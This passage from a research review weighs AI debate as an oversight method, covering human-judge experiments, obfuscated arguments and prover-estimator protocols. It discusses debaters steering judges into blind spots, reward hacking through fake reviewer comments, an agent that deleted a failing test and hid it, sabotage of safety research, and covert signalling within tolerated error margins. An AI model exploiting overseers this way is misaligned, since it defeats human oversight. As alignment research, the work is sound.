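Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics. The true lead among sceptics could easily be zero, but so could the true difference between the groups, so it isn't clear that debate helps one group more. If the difference is real, it may be because sceptics resisted consultants better. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, 61% of sceptics kept their answer, compared with 40% of judges with mainstream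 views.

The study is a weaker test of strong prior beliefs than its recruitment of pandemic sceptics suggests. Before the debates, people with mainstream views got 64.2% of the claims right and sceptics got 62.0%, so general views about the pandemic evidently didn't determine whether someone knew how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. Debate might have helped sceptics less on questions where their beliefs strongly favoured the wrong answer.

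The comparison between formats is also flawed because all 68 people did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They didn't know much more about the claims, since both groups started at just over 60%, but they may have been better at using arguments. Comparing the same 51 people in both formats would remove the effect of selection but not of practice.

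The published abstract of Rahman and colleagues also covers claims about climate change, and reports that judges were 4 to 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the two subjects.

### Confidence after debate and consultancy

The Brier score measures confidence and accuracy together. It is the average of

(c − y)²,

where c is the judge's confidence in their answer, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

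Before hearing any arguments, Rahman and colleagues' judges scored 0.272 in the debate sessions and 0.266 in the consultancy sessions. The judges were right more than 60% of the time, but both scores are worse than 0.25 because the judges were too sure of their wrong answers. Debate improved the score to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it to 0.335.

A score of 0.335 is as bad as that of a judge who is right 60% of the time and 91% sure of every answer. A score of 0.231 corresponds to being right 70% of the time and 85% sure of every answer. A judge with that same accuracy who was always 70% sure would have scored 0.21, so judges were overconfident after debate too, but much less so.

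The confidence scale ran from 0 to 100, and some people may have entered 20 to mean they were mostly guessing. If the researchers treated 20 as a probability, the score would count it as 80% confidence in the other answer. This makes the comparison with 0.25 a little uncertain, but it matters less for the comparison between formats, because people used the same scale before and after each one.

### Unfamiliar science

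People knew something about the pandemic from living through it. They were less likely to know about Carro and colleagues' subjects, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computing, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up. Each participant judged only one debate, choosing between a true and a false statement before and after reading it. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and participants couldn't ask them questions.

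One debate was about US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the US banned such flights and so held back an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest one replied that the research had shown reliable supersonic flight to be out of reach, and that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. Unless the judge remembers Concorde, they have to decide which debater to believe.

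| | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant. Of the 23 judges who changed their answer, 19 switched to the right one. But only 53 of the 92 judges (57.6%) were right after the debate. The 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 67%, which includes 50%, so the result does not show that they did better than guessing.

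### The low starting point

Judges in the main debate condition started at 41.3%, while those in the study's other four conditions started between 50% and 52%. The judges' general beliefs about the topic partly explain the low start, but it was probably mostly bad luck, because the other conditions had a similar mix of beliefs. The researchers wanted about half the judges to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, which makes the false statement more plausible. Judges who held one began at 20% and reached 44%, while those with a true general belief went from 62% to 70%.

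Low initial accuracy is easier to improve because there are more wrong answers to correct. Since 54 of the 92 judges started wrong, 13 or 14 of the 23 changes of mind would have corrected wrong answers even if the changes had been unrelated to the truth, and accuracy would have risen by about 4 points. It actually rose by 16 points. Changes unrelated to the truth would produce a result this lopsided only about 1% of the time.

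Two other groups in the study allow a better estimate. They read debates in the same way and answered alone before discussing the question with others. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% in one group of 127 and from 50% to 54% in another of 105. With the original 92 included, accuracy across all 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The interval around the second figure is about 53% to 64%, which excludes 50%. Debate seems to have improved judges' accuracy from roughly chance, and majority votes among three judges were slightly more accurate than individual judgments.

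Some of the remaining error may come from mistakes in the answer key rather than from the judges. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA, without having experts check them. Any mistakes in the key would usually push measured accuracy towards 50%.

### Does the benefit carry over to related questions?

The 89 judges in the last row of the table read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question on another. For example, a judge who had read about the 1970s ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The 89 judges were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as judges who answered the question they had read about. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to other subtopics.

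The evidence for this is thin. The researchers' interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, and the true difference between the two groups could be 13 points or more in either direction. Even a clear result would show only a limited kind of transfer. All the false statements on a topic fit the same false general belief, so a judge who learns that Concorde carried passengers can use that fact to answer several of the questions without getting better at judging arguments.

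The researchers also required the dishonest debater to defend the false general belief throughout. This stopped the two models from drifting towards the same position, but it probably made lying harder. Without this rule, the dishonest debater could have admitted that Concorde existed and disputed only the details of US policy. Fewer judges would know about those details, so they might have been less accurate.

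### Fixing wrong answers and keeping right ones

In both studies, debate's advantage over consultancy came almost entirely from protecting answers that were already right. The counts of people who changed their minds give these shares, using all 324 judges for the debates on unfamiliar science:

| | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, Rahman and colleagues | 45% | 15% |
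| Consultancy, Rahman and colleagues | 46% | 31% |
| Debate, Carro and colleagues | 35% | 16% |
| Consultancy, Carro and colleagues | 41% | 44% |

A consultant is right half the time and persuasive either way, so it corrects many of the judges' mistakes and causes about as many new ones. Adding an opponent made judges much less likely to abandon a right answer, but no more likely to abandon a wrong one.

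In these studies, more than half of the judges who started with a wrong answer still had it after the debate. This limits how useful debate would be on questions where people's first impression is wrong. Consultants who were right corrected slightly more of these judges, but a developer can't use this because nobody would know in advance which consultants were right.

Consultancy also raised judges' confidence more than debate did. On unfamiliar science, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancy, while accuracy fell slightly. After debate, confidence rose from 58% to 68%. Hearing an opponent seems to remind judges that there is another side, even when they can't tell which side is right.

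### When the wrong side argues badly

Researchers at New York University tried to create a larger gap in expertise by having people who couldn't program judge debates about computer code. The judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the function would produce, using a search engine if they wished. They could read the code, but most couldn't work out the answer unaided. People may similarly be unable to follow a very capable AI system's reasoning even when they can read all of it.

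The team ran two small pilots with five judges who had already taken part in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies. GPT-4 Turbo argued in the first pilot and Claude 3 Opus in the second, which used harder code.

The models were poor at defending wrong answers. One function counted the sentences beginning with "I" in the input "Hello world", so the correct answer was obviously 0. A consultant assigned to defend the answer 1 claimed that the text met the condition through a "unique, conceptual logic", and the judge took this vagueness as a sign of lying. Another consultant said that 14 is less than 5, and one debater called its own answer implausible. On the harder code, models defending the right answer made mistakes too. Claude 3 Opus also refused to help if its instructions contained any hint of misleading people, so the researchers had to remove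 such wording.

Judges did so well in consultancy that the researchers stopped the project without drawing a conclusion about debate. They had wanted a setting where a lone dishonest expert often fools a non-expert, because an experiment can't otherwise show whether adding an opponent helps. A high score is also weak evidence of a judge's ability if the dishonest expert is incompetent.

The GPT-4 consultants in Michael and colleagues' study were also bad at lying, so those sessions were a poor test of the judges. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges were right only 37% of the time after hearing a consultant argue for the wrong answer, so GPT-4o was deceptive enough to test them on claims about COVID-19. But a model may still defend the truth more skilfully than a falsehood, and judges may benefit from that difference without being able to assess the evidence. If so, their accuracy could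 fall as models get better at arguing for either side. The code pilots used models from 2024, and current ones could probably defend a wrong output much better.

The judges hardly used the search engine, visiting fewer than one website per session on average. They could have asked each model what to search for, then looked for information that would favor one side over the other.

### When a little checking hurts

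In a small test, AI judges became less accurate when they could check a few claims. The debates were about three invented worlds, each with a page-long description that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The judge could ask another model a limited number of questions. That model had the description and answered whether the description supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't address it.

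The stronger of the two judges chose the dishonest debater in 1.9% of 318 debates with no questions. Its error rate rose to 8.8% with one question and 9.4% with two, then fell to 5.3% with five. It made no mistakes with twenty questions, in a smaller sample of 39 debates. The weaker judge's error rate rose from 18.6% with no questions to 26.1% with two.

The stronger judge's new mistakes came mostly from misleading answers by the checking model. In one debate, the judge asked whether a government had paid a fine "without dispute", according to the description. The government had paid, but the description didn't mention whether anyone disputed the fine. The checking model answered "no" instead of "not addressed", which made an honest debater look wrong. The weaker judge was more likely to check a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trust that debater's conclusion.

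The first kind of mistake comes partly from a flaw in the checking model. The test was also easy, since the stronger judge was right 98% of the time without checking anything. In one sample debate, the dishonest side admitted the main facts against it and could only call them misleading.

People could also make the second kind of mistake. True but irrelevant remarks can sway them, and the freelancers in *Confirmation bias* became more confident in wrong answers after researching them. The risk is greatest when the judge can check only a few claims and lets a debater choose which ones.

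### Ranking the studies by what judges could check

Judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective stories had no verified quotes, but the researchers had told the AI debaters not to invent facts. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which averages about 52%. Liu and colleagues interpret the difference as an effect of speaking order. However, there were only four stories, two with each order, and the two in which that side spoke second may have been harder.

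The studies with usable figures are listed here from the most checking to the least:

| Study | What the judge could rely on | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotes from a hidden story | 88% | 78% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotes from a hidden story | 84% | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | General knowledge of the pandemic | 70% | 60% |
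| Liu and colleagues | The debaters' instructions not to invent facts | about 52% | – |
| Carro and colleagues | Very little | 58% | 49% |

Judges are much less accurate without verified quotes. This may be because they can confirm a quote, but have only the debaters' testimony when a claim can't be checked. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which reports experiments on code and logic, draws a similar distinction when it advises developers to find out whether a judge uses a critique as an opportunity to verify or as testimony.

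Debate's lead over consultancy is between 9 and 10 points in all four studies that measured both. An opponent may therefore help judges about as much when they can't check anything as when they can, although judges become less accurate in both formats. The close match between studies is partly luck, since the lead on unfamiliar science could be anything from −6 to 24 points. Michael and colleagues also found no lead when GPT-4 replaced the human experts.

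The ranking can't show that judges were less accurate because they couldn't check the claims, since the studies differ in too many other ways. Khan and colleagues selected their judges carefully and employed them for weeks, while Carro and colleagues' judges each read one debate of about 600 words. The debaters ranged from students to Claude Opus 4.5, and the wrong answers were more tempting in some studies than in others. Judges with more access to the text weren't always more accurate, either. Parrish and colleagues let judges search the whole story, but the judges had hard questions and little time, and they answered only about 72% correctly.

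Researchers could isolate the effect of checking by showing two groups of people the same debates and telling only one group which quotes had been verified by software. None of these studies did this with human judges.

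## How much error by the judge can debate tolerate?

In most experiments where people judged debates, the judges were right between 58% and 88% of the time. Whether that is accurate enough for training depends less on the average than on which questions judges get wrong and whether debaters can steer the debate towards those questions.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on nine tenths of questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%, as high as in the human debates about hidden stories. A debater who always tells the truth therefore wins 84% of the time. But the false side wins 70% of debates on the last tenth of questions, so a debater who lies only on those wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88% overall. Training will favour this strategy if the model can recognize those questions.

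Now take a judge who is right only 60% of the time, but on every kind of question. Training with this judge would need more debates, because the reward is noisier, but honesty would always be the better strategy. In general, if questions of kind *i* make up a share wᵢ of the total and the true side wins a share aᵢ of debates about them, the most a debater can win by choosing sides freely is

Σ wᵢ × max(aᵢ, 1 − aᵢ).

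Training favours the truth on a kind of question only if aᵢ is above 50%, whatever the average is.

We can roughly estimate when aᵢ falls that low from the experiments on claims that judges couldn't check. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, judges kept 85% of their right first answers and corrected 45% of their wrong ones. If a share *s* of judges start out right, the true side wins 0.85*s* + 0.45(1 − *s*) of the verdicts, which is more than half when *s* is above about 13%. With Carro and colleagues' rates of 84% and 35%, the true side wins more than half when *s* is above about 31%.

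On these figures, debate could favour the truth even when most people start out wrong. But the rates are averages over many questions, and people probably hold on more firmly to a misconception that nearly everyone shares. In Carro and colleagues' study, only 44% of the judges who held a false general belief about the topic were right after the debate. The debaters in both studies also hadn't been trained against these judges.

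### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

A developer might try to avoid the judge's weak spots by asking the judge only easy questions. In recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into smaller claims that together support it, and the opponent picks one to dispute. The debaters repeat this with the disputed claim until what remains is simple enough for the judge to decide. If each split halves the argument, a million-step argument is reduced to a single step in about 20 rounds.

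*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that proposes a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing through it, and the second disputes a single step, a call to a shared library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program uses a different version. The judge now only has to look up the version, without understanding the rest of the change.

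*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses debates about calculations made of simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the disputed result and its two inputs. For a calculation with *s* steps, this is at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. The paper leaves open how the amount of reading changes when the judge has to answer questions about human values.

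This efficiency makes the judge's mistakes more serious. When a verdict depends on a single check, a mistake in that check makes the verdict wrong.

### Steering the dispute into a blind spot

Suppose 2% of claims fall in a blind spot that most judges share. If someone picked the disputed claim at random, the judge would be wrong only 2% of the time. But an argument of 100 independent claims contains at least one from the blind spot with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the argument needs all 100 claims, a dishonest critic who can recognize the blind spot can dispute a true claim there and win.

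When a dishonest debater is defending an argument, the opponent chooses which claim to dispute. But the debater can design the argument so that its one false claim falls in the judge's blind spot, and the honest opponent then loses even after disputing the right claim.

The 87% depends on the claims being independent. If they came in ten groups of ten, and each group was entirely inside or outside the blind spot, the probability would be 18%. For independent claims, the probability also rises with the length of the argument, from 64% for 50 claims to 98% for 200.

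*What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) makes the same argument in general terms. When a judge makes systematic errors, debaters can steer the argument towards those errors, and a jury helps only if its members make different mistakes. A debater who learns to win this way is hacking the judge, and may do so without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever wins.

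Liu and colleagues carried out a small version of this search when preparing their detective debates. They had a language model add jargon, fallacies or extra length to one side's speeches, and tested the results on six AI judges. They kept a version only if it moved at least one of these judges towards the altered side and none away from it, and otherwise generated a new one. The versions that passed also moved human verdicts, although no human had helped select them. A debater in training would have far more attempts, with feedback from the judge it has to persuade. But the researchers told their model which techniques to use, so the study doesn't show that a debater would discover them through training.

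### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Recursive debate can fail even if the judge never makes a mistake about a small claim. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report experiments from 2020 in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, debaters would use an ambiguous term and later choose whichever meaning suited them. They stopped this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater that was saved when it made the statement and so doesn't know what was said afterward. In these experiments, a teammate played the copy.

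They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can locate the flaw. The simplest example comes from logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is as likely to be true as false. She then asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, while the second counts as true in formal logic. Bob knows one of them must be wrong but can't tell which. Alice can defend each claim by splitting it the same way, which gives four claims, of which still only one is false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and checking one at random would find the false one about 0.1% of the time.

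The physics debaters did something similar with more natural claims. A dishonest debater would look for a relevant claim that was probably true if their answer was right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer was wrong, then build on it. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, debaters could do this for every physics question they studied, but the two had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments.

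An honest debater can say that a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument and two debaters who disagree about how likely it is to contain a flaw. Checking one claim at random hardly helps, because a false argument with one bad claim among 1,024 passes 99.9% of the time. Concluding that an argument is sound because this check found no flaw is therefore a weak argument from ignorance.

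Sometimes the honest debater can explain why nobody has found the flaw. For example, a quick test can show that a very large number has factors without finding any. A dishonest debater might claim that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims is false, but working out which could be as hard as factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano expect that the honest debater could convince the judge of this. In the physics debates, however, an expert might only have a feeling, from solving many similar problems, that the other side's approach was needlessly messy, and that feeling is hard to convey to a layperson.

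### How confident the judge has to be

Debaters can't always call a claim true or false, so the physics debaters could also state probabilities. Rewarding whoever was closer would favour overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% beats one who says 98% whenever the claim turns out true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by a logarithmic rule, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

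This rule rewards honesty only if the judge can tell very similar probabilities apart. In one honest argument, there were already about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out, and the largest disagreement over any of the final claims was between about 100% and 96%. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%. If the judge's own probability is *p*, the honest debater scores higher when

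*p* × ln(0.999/0.96) + (1 − *p*) × ln(0.001/0.04) > 0,

which requires *p* to be above about 98.9%. Barnes and Christiano say that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident, and that this is probably unreasonable. After the debates on unfamiliar science, judges' average confidence was about nine points above their accuracy, so judges like these are unlikely to distinguish 96% from 99%.

### Prover-estimator debate

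Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the honest side can defeat an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into supporting claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely the answer and each claim are to be true. Alice then earns a reward if she correctly says that one of Bob's estimates is too high or too low, and loses if she gets the direction wrong. The reward is proportional to how far off the estimate is. She picks one claim to split further, and the process repeats. In most rounds, Bob's earlier estimates are checked against his new ones, but in the last round they are checked against a human's judgement.

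Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument from 100 claims, exactly one of which is false. Bob says that each claim is 99% likely to be true, but that they can't all be true, so the conclusion is false. Alice can gain much only by pointing to the false claim, where Bob's estimate is off by 99 percentage points. But she doesn't know which claim is false, and Bob's estimates for the others are off by only one point, so Bob wins.

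A dishonest Bob could try the same thing against an honest argument by casting slight doubt on each of 100 true claims. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. Roughly, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of changing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of studies do, then a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. This gives ρ = 4. The same calculation for other arguments shows how much stability matters:

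| Argument | ρ | Limit on the chance of a wrong conclusion if each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of studies agree, and a majority is enough | 4 | 8% |
| 50 of 99 studies agree, and a majority is enough | 50 | 100% (no protection) |
| 100 claims, all of them needed | 100 | 100% (no protection) |

The 8% limit holds even if mistakes tend to happen together, but it requires every claim to have a small chance of being wrong. If all the studies rely on a measurement that the judge wrongly trusts, that condition fails, and a large majority of studies doesn't protect against error.

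On average, Alice can't gain from an unstable argument if she is dishonest, but the protocol also rejects a true answer when the only arguments for it are unstable. A revision in July 2026 corrected the definition of stability used in an early version of the proof. The guarantee still covers only the average over many questions, so a debater could be dishonest on a small share of them. It also assumes that the human's judgement in the last round is correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they have yet to solve.

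### Sampling claims from a sturdy argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that covers the same kind of argument but gives a guarantee for each individual question. Bob can win immediately by showing that Alice's argument depends too much on single claims. Otherwise he picks one claim at random for further debate. He gives each claim a weight, keeping the sum of all weights, ρ, as small as possible while ensuring that any set of mistakes large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. If he picks claims in proportion to their weights, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever Alice's conclusion is false.

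Over *d* rounds, the chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, and about 293 runs would catch a false answer 99% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 others, checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 final claims. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

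These figures assume that the human judges the final claims correctly. Suppose instead that the human wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently in each run. If one failure is enough to reject an answer, an honest Alice would fail at least once in 293 runs about 99.7% of the time. A developer could count failures instead, but an honest Alice would fail 2% of runs and a dishonest one could fail as few as 3.5%, so telling them apart would take many more runs and a good estimate of the human's error rate. Counting failures doesn't work if the human consistently accepts the false claims a dishonest Alice relies on, because she then fails no more often than an honest debater.

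### Assuming that people are rarely wrong

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* tries to build human error into the protocol. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, and that no one knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, chooses up to that share of the questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of these, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters are powerful enough, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive that many errors, whichever questions they affected.

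If ε is 2% of the claims in Alice's own argument, Bob can overturn two out of every 100. Her argument then fails if it needs all of its claims, but not if two thirds of them support her and she needs only a majority.

It is hard to decide which questions the 2% error rate should be measured on. A judge who is wrong on 2% of the questions people normally ask may be wrong on most of the questions trained debaters raise, because the debaters may have learned to look for that 2%. Developers can see which questions come up in debates, but would still have to assume the judge's error rate on them.

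In the comments, Wei Dai raised a problem for honest debaters as well. The questions that bear on a particular dispute are a tiny share of all questions, so Bob could put every one of them in his set. In the case of the AI agent that deleted a failing test, he could overrule the judge on everything to do with that agent, and Alice could never win. If Bob's set is instead limited to a share of the questions within the debate, he can overrule the judge on far fewer of them, but a developer then needs to know how often people are wrong about those questions.

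Irving's second reply to Dai's question about how to measure the error rate was to raise ε until debate is no longer useful for the task, then lower it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing", because it sets the tolerance by what is practical for the developer, not by how often people are wrong. Another commenter objected that one number can't describe human error, since people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. Results from Liu and colleagues support this objection by suggesting that a judge's error rate depends partly on how a debater words the argument, as well as on the question.

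*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) also depends on limiting human error. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and this one concerns an AI agent that might sabotage the research it does inside an AI company. It relies on debate training to make the agent mostly honest, and on the company to tolerate some errors. This is reasonable if the remaining errors are scattered over many small decisions. A debater trained by the 84% judge would be honest on 90% of questions, but the company couldn't tolerate dishonesty on the other 10% if one of those questions was whether the agent had faked a safety result.

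### Misleading a judge who reaches the right verdict

A judge who tolerates small errors gives debaters some freedom even when every verdict is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models a debate in which Alice reports a probability at each step, and the judge rejects a report only if it is off by more than a fixed margin. Alice can therefore shift each report slightly in one direction to convey something about a question the judge was not asked to decide. Small enough shifts don't reduce her chance of winning, but the total information they carry grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

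Holland and colleagues suggest checking for shifts that persist over several rounds, which would leave less room for this but give the judge more work. Their calculations measure how much information a debate reveals, not how much it changes anyone's beliefs. People may be easier to influence than these calculations suggest, because debaters can also choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. A debater arguing about the deleted test could win honestly while choosing examples that make the judge trust AI agents more in general.

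### When there is no small false claim

All these protocols need an argument that breaks down into claims a person can judge, and a rule for combining those judgments. In Li and colleagues' protocol, everyone agrees on the rule in advance, for example that a majority of studies is enough. In an informal argument, the debaters may agree on every fact and disagree only about how much each one should count.

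Suppose Alice and Bob agree that the agent deleted the test two minutes after it failed, left the deletion out of its report, and kept a duplicate of the test. If we start from even odds and treat the facts as independent, the timing might deserve a weight of 3 to 1 in favor of the agent hiding a fault, the omission 2 to 1 in favor, and the duplicate 4 to 1 against. The combined odds are 3 × 2 / 4 = 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance that the agent was hiding a fault. If Bob persuades the judge that the timing deserves only 1.5 to 1, the chance falls to 43% and the verdict changes. Bob can do this without stating a false fact that Alice could expose.

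The debaters could argue about the weight by asking how often agents delete tests just after a failure when they have nothing to hide. The judge might be able to check the answer if there are good records, but otherwise the debate ends with two unsourced figures. It may also end with a question of value, for which the theory can only assume that the human's answer is right.

Experts face a similar limit when they know more than they can spell out. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90% confident about many more questions than they can answer with an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An experienced engineer may recognize the signs of a cover-up from having seen hundreds of deleted tests. To persuade the judge, the engineer would have to turn that experience into separate claims, and the argument may be long, fragile and unlike the reasoning that led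 to the answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most important questions fall into two groups. Software could check mathematical proofs, which fail if a single step is wrong, and prover-estimator debate could handle conclusions drawn from a lot of noisy evidence, which tend to be stable. Many informal arguments would fit neither group. For instance, the case for the agent's innocence may depend almost entirely on whether it knew about the duplicate test.

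How much error a debate can tolerate therefore depends on how one-sided the evidence is. If the three facts together favoured one side by 20 to 1, the judge could misjudge the weight of each by a factor of two in the same direction and still reach the right verdict, with odds of 2.5 to 1. If the facts favoured that side by only 1.5 to 1, a single mistake of that size would be enough to reverse the verdict.

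## Does training debaters to win make them more truthful or only more convincing?

A judge's mistakes matter most if debaters learn to cause them. Training rewards whatever wins, so debaters should become more truthful if opponents usually expose false claims, because being right is then the easiest way to win. But if judges fall for certain tricks more reliably than they recognize the truth, both sides should learn the tricks. A model may also do both, learning to give better answers and, when it plays the critic, to attack good answers dishonestly.

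### Selecting persuasive arguments

Researchers can imitate training with less compute by using best-of-N selection. Khan and colleagues, for example, had the debater write 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive one. This makes the arguments more persuasive without changing the model. The best of 16 versions has an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of being in the most persuasive tenth of what the model would write.

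Khan and colleagues also created 20 debaters from four AI models by varying the amount of selection and revision. They ran a tournament with an AI judge, rated each debater by its wins, and then had each one debate a copy of itself on new questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. But in consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

A simple model shows why persuasiveness does more harm in consultancy than in debate. Suppose a judge accepts a consultant's answer whenever the argument seems strong enough, which happens for 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The judge is then right 70% of the time. If every argument becomes one standard deviation more persuasive, then on the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for fallacies, the judge accepts 97% of right answers and 77% of wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 60%. In a debate,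 the same boost to both sides cancels out, and accuracy stays at about 78%.

Judges become more accurate only if the side defending the right answer gains more persuasiveness than the side defending the wrong one. Khan and colleagues found that this happened in debate, and they credit it for the higher accuracy. In consultancy, the wrong side gained more. They suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. But that should also be true in debate, so something else must have outweighed it there. Verified quotes are a plausible explanation, because the more persuasive debaters used more of them and a story usually contains better quotes for the right answer.

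The trend is weaker evidence about training than it looks, because a debater's rating depended mostly on which model it used. The comparison is therefore partly between more and less capable models. Khan and colleagues also tested two lower-rated debaters with human judges, who were less accurate in these debates than in any of the experiments with GPT-4. But the human judges were about equally accurate with both debaters, although the AI judges' ratings implied that one would beat the other 69% of the time. People and AI judges may therefore find different arguments persuasive.

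### Training on hidden stories

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, reports an early attempt to actually train debaters. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers to questions about a story hidden from the judge, without seeing each other's arguments. Training reinforced whichever argument the judge, also an AI, preferred. The debaters became more convincing, but stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% when it was also trained on the right answers, which a developer wouldn't have for the questions that matter.

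Arnesen, Rein and Michael had more success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. At each turn, their model wrote two versions of a speech and continued the debate from both. It then learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was an AI model they had trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments. On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the debaters before this training, although nobody had told the debaters which answers were right. Training consultants to persuade the same judge had no clear effect on its accuracy.

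By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to an AI judge that had played no part in training. The two judges' win rates for successive versions of the debater had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultant. The consultants had evidently learned some tricks that worked mainly on the judge they were trained with.

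These results support the hopeful prediction, though not quite for the expected reason. Most of debate's advantage came from showing the judge both sides, and little of it came from either side refuting the other. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 75% after reading speeches by two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 77% in debates.

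### Training on mathematics

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate where the judge could read everything relevant. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing the task better. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked each solution. A weaker AI judge ruled eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right or wrong. The solver's reward was the share of "right" verdicts, and the critic's was the share of "wrong" verdicts.

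| What the solver's reward came from | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| A judge who saw only the solution | 72.6% |
| A judge who also saw a critique | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, or 45%. The gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics make it look more certain than it is, because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

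A larger difference appeared as training continued. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver had learned to include fake comments on its solution from others, such as the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained them. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point difference because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

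Simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, but the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. People agree more when they compare arguments in pairs, but that doesn't necessarily make their judgments harder to manipulate.

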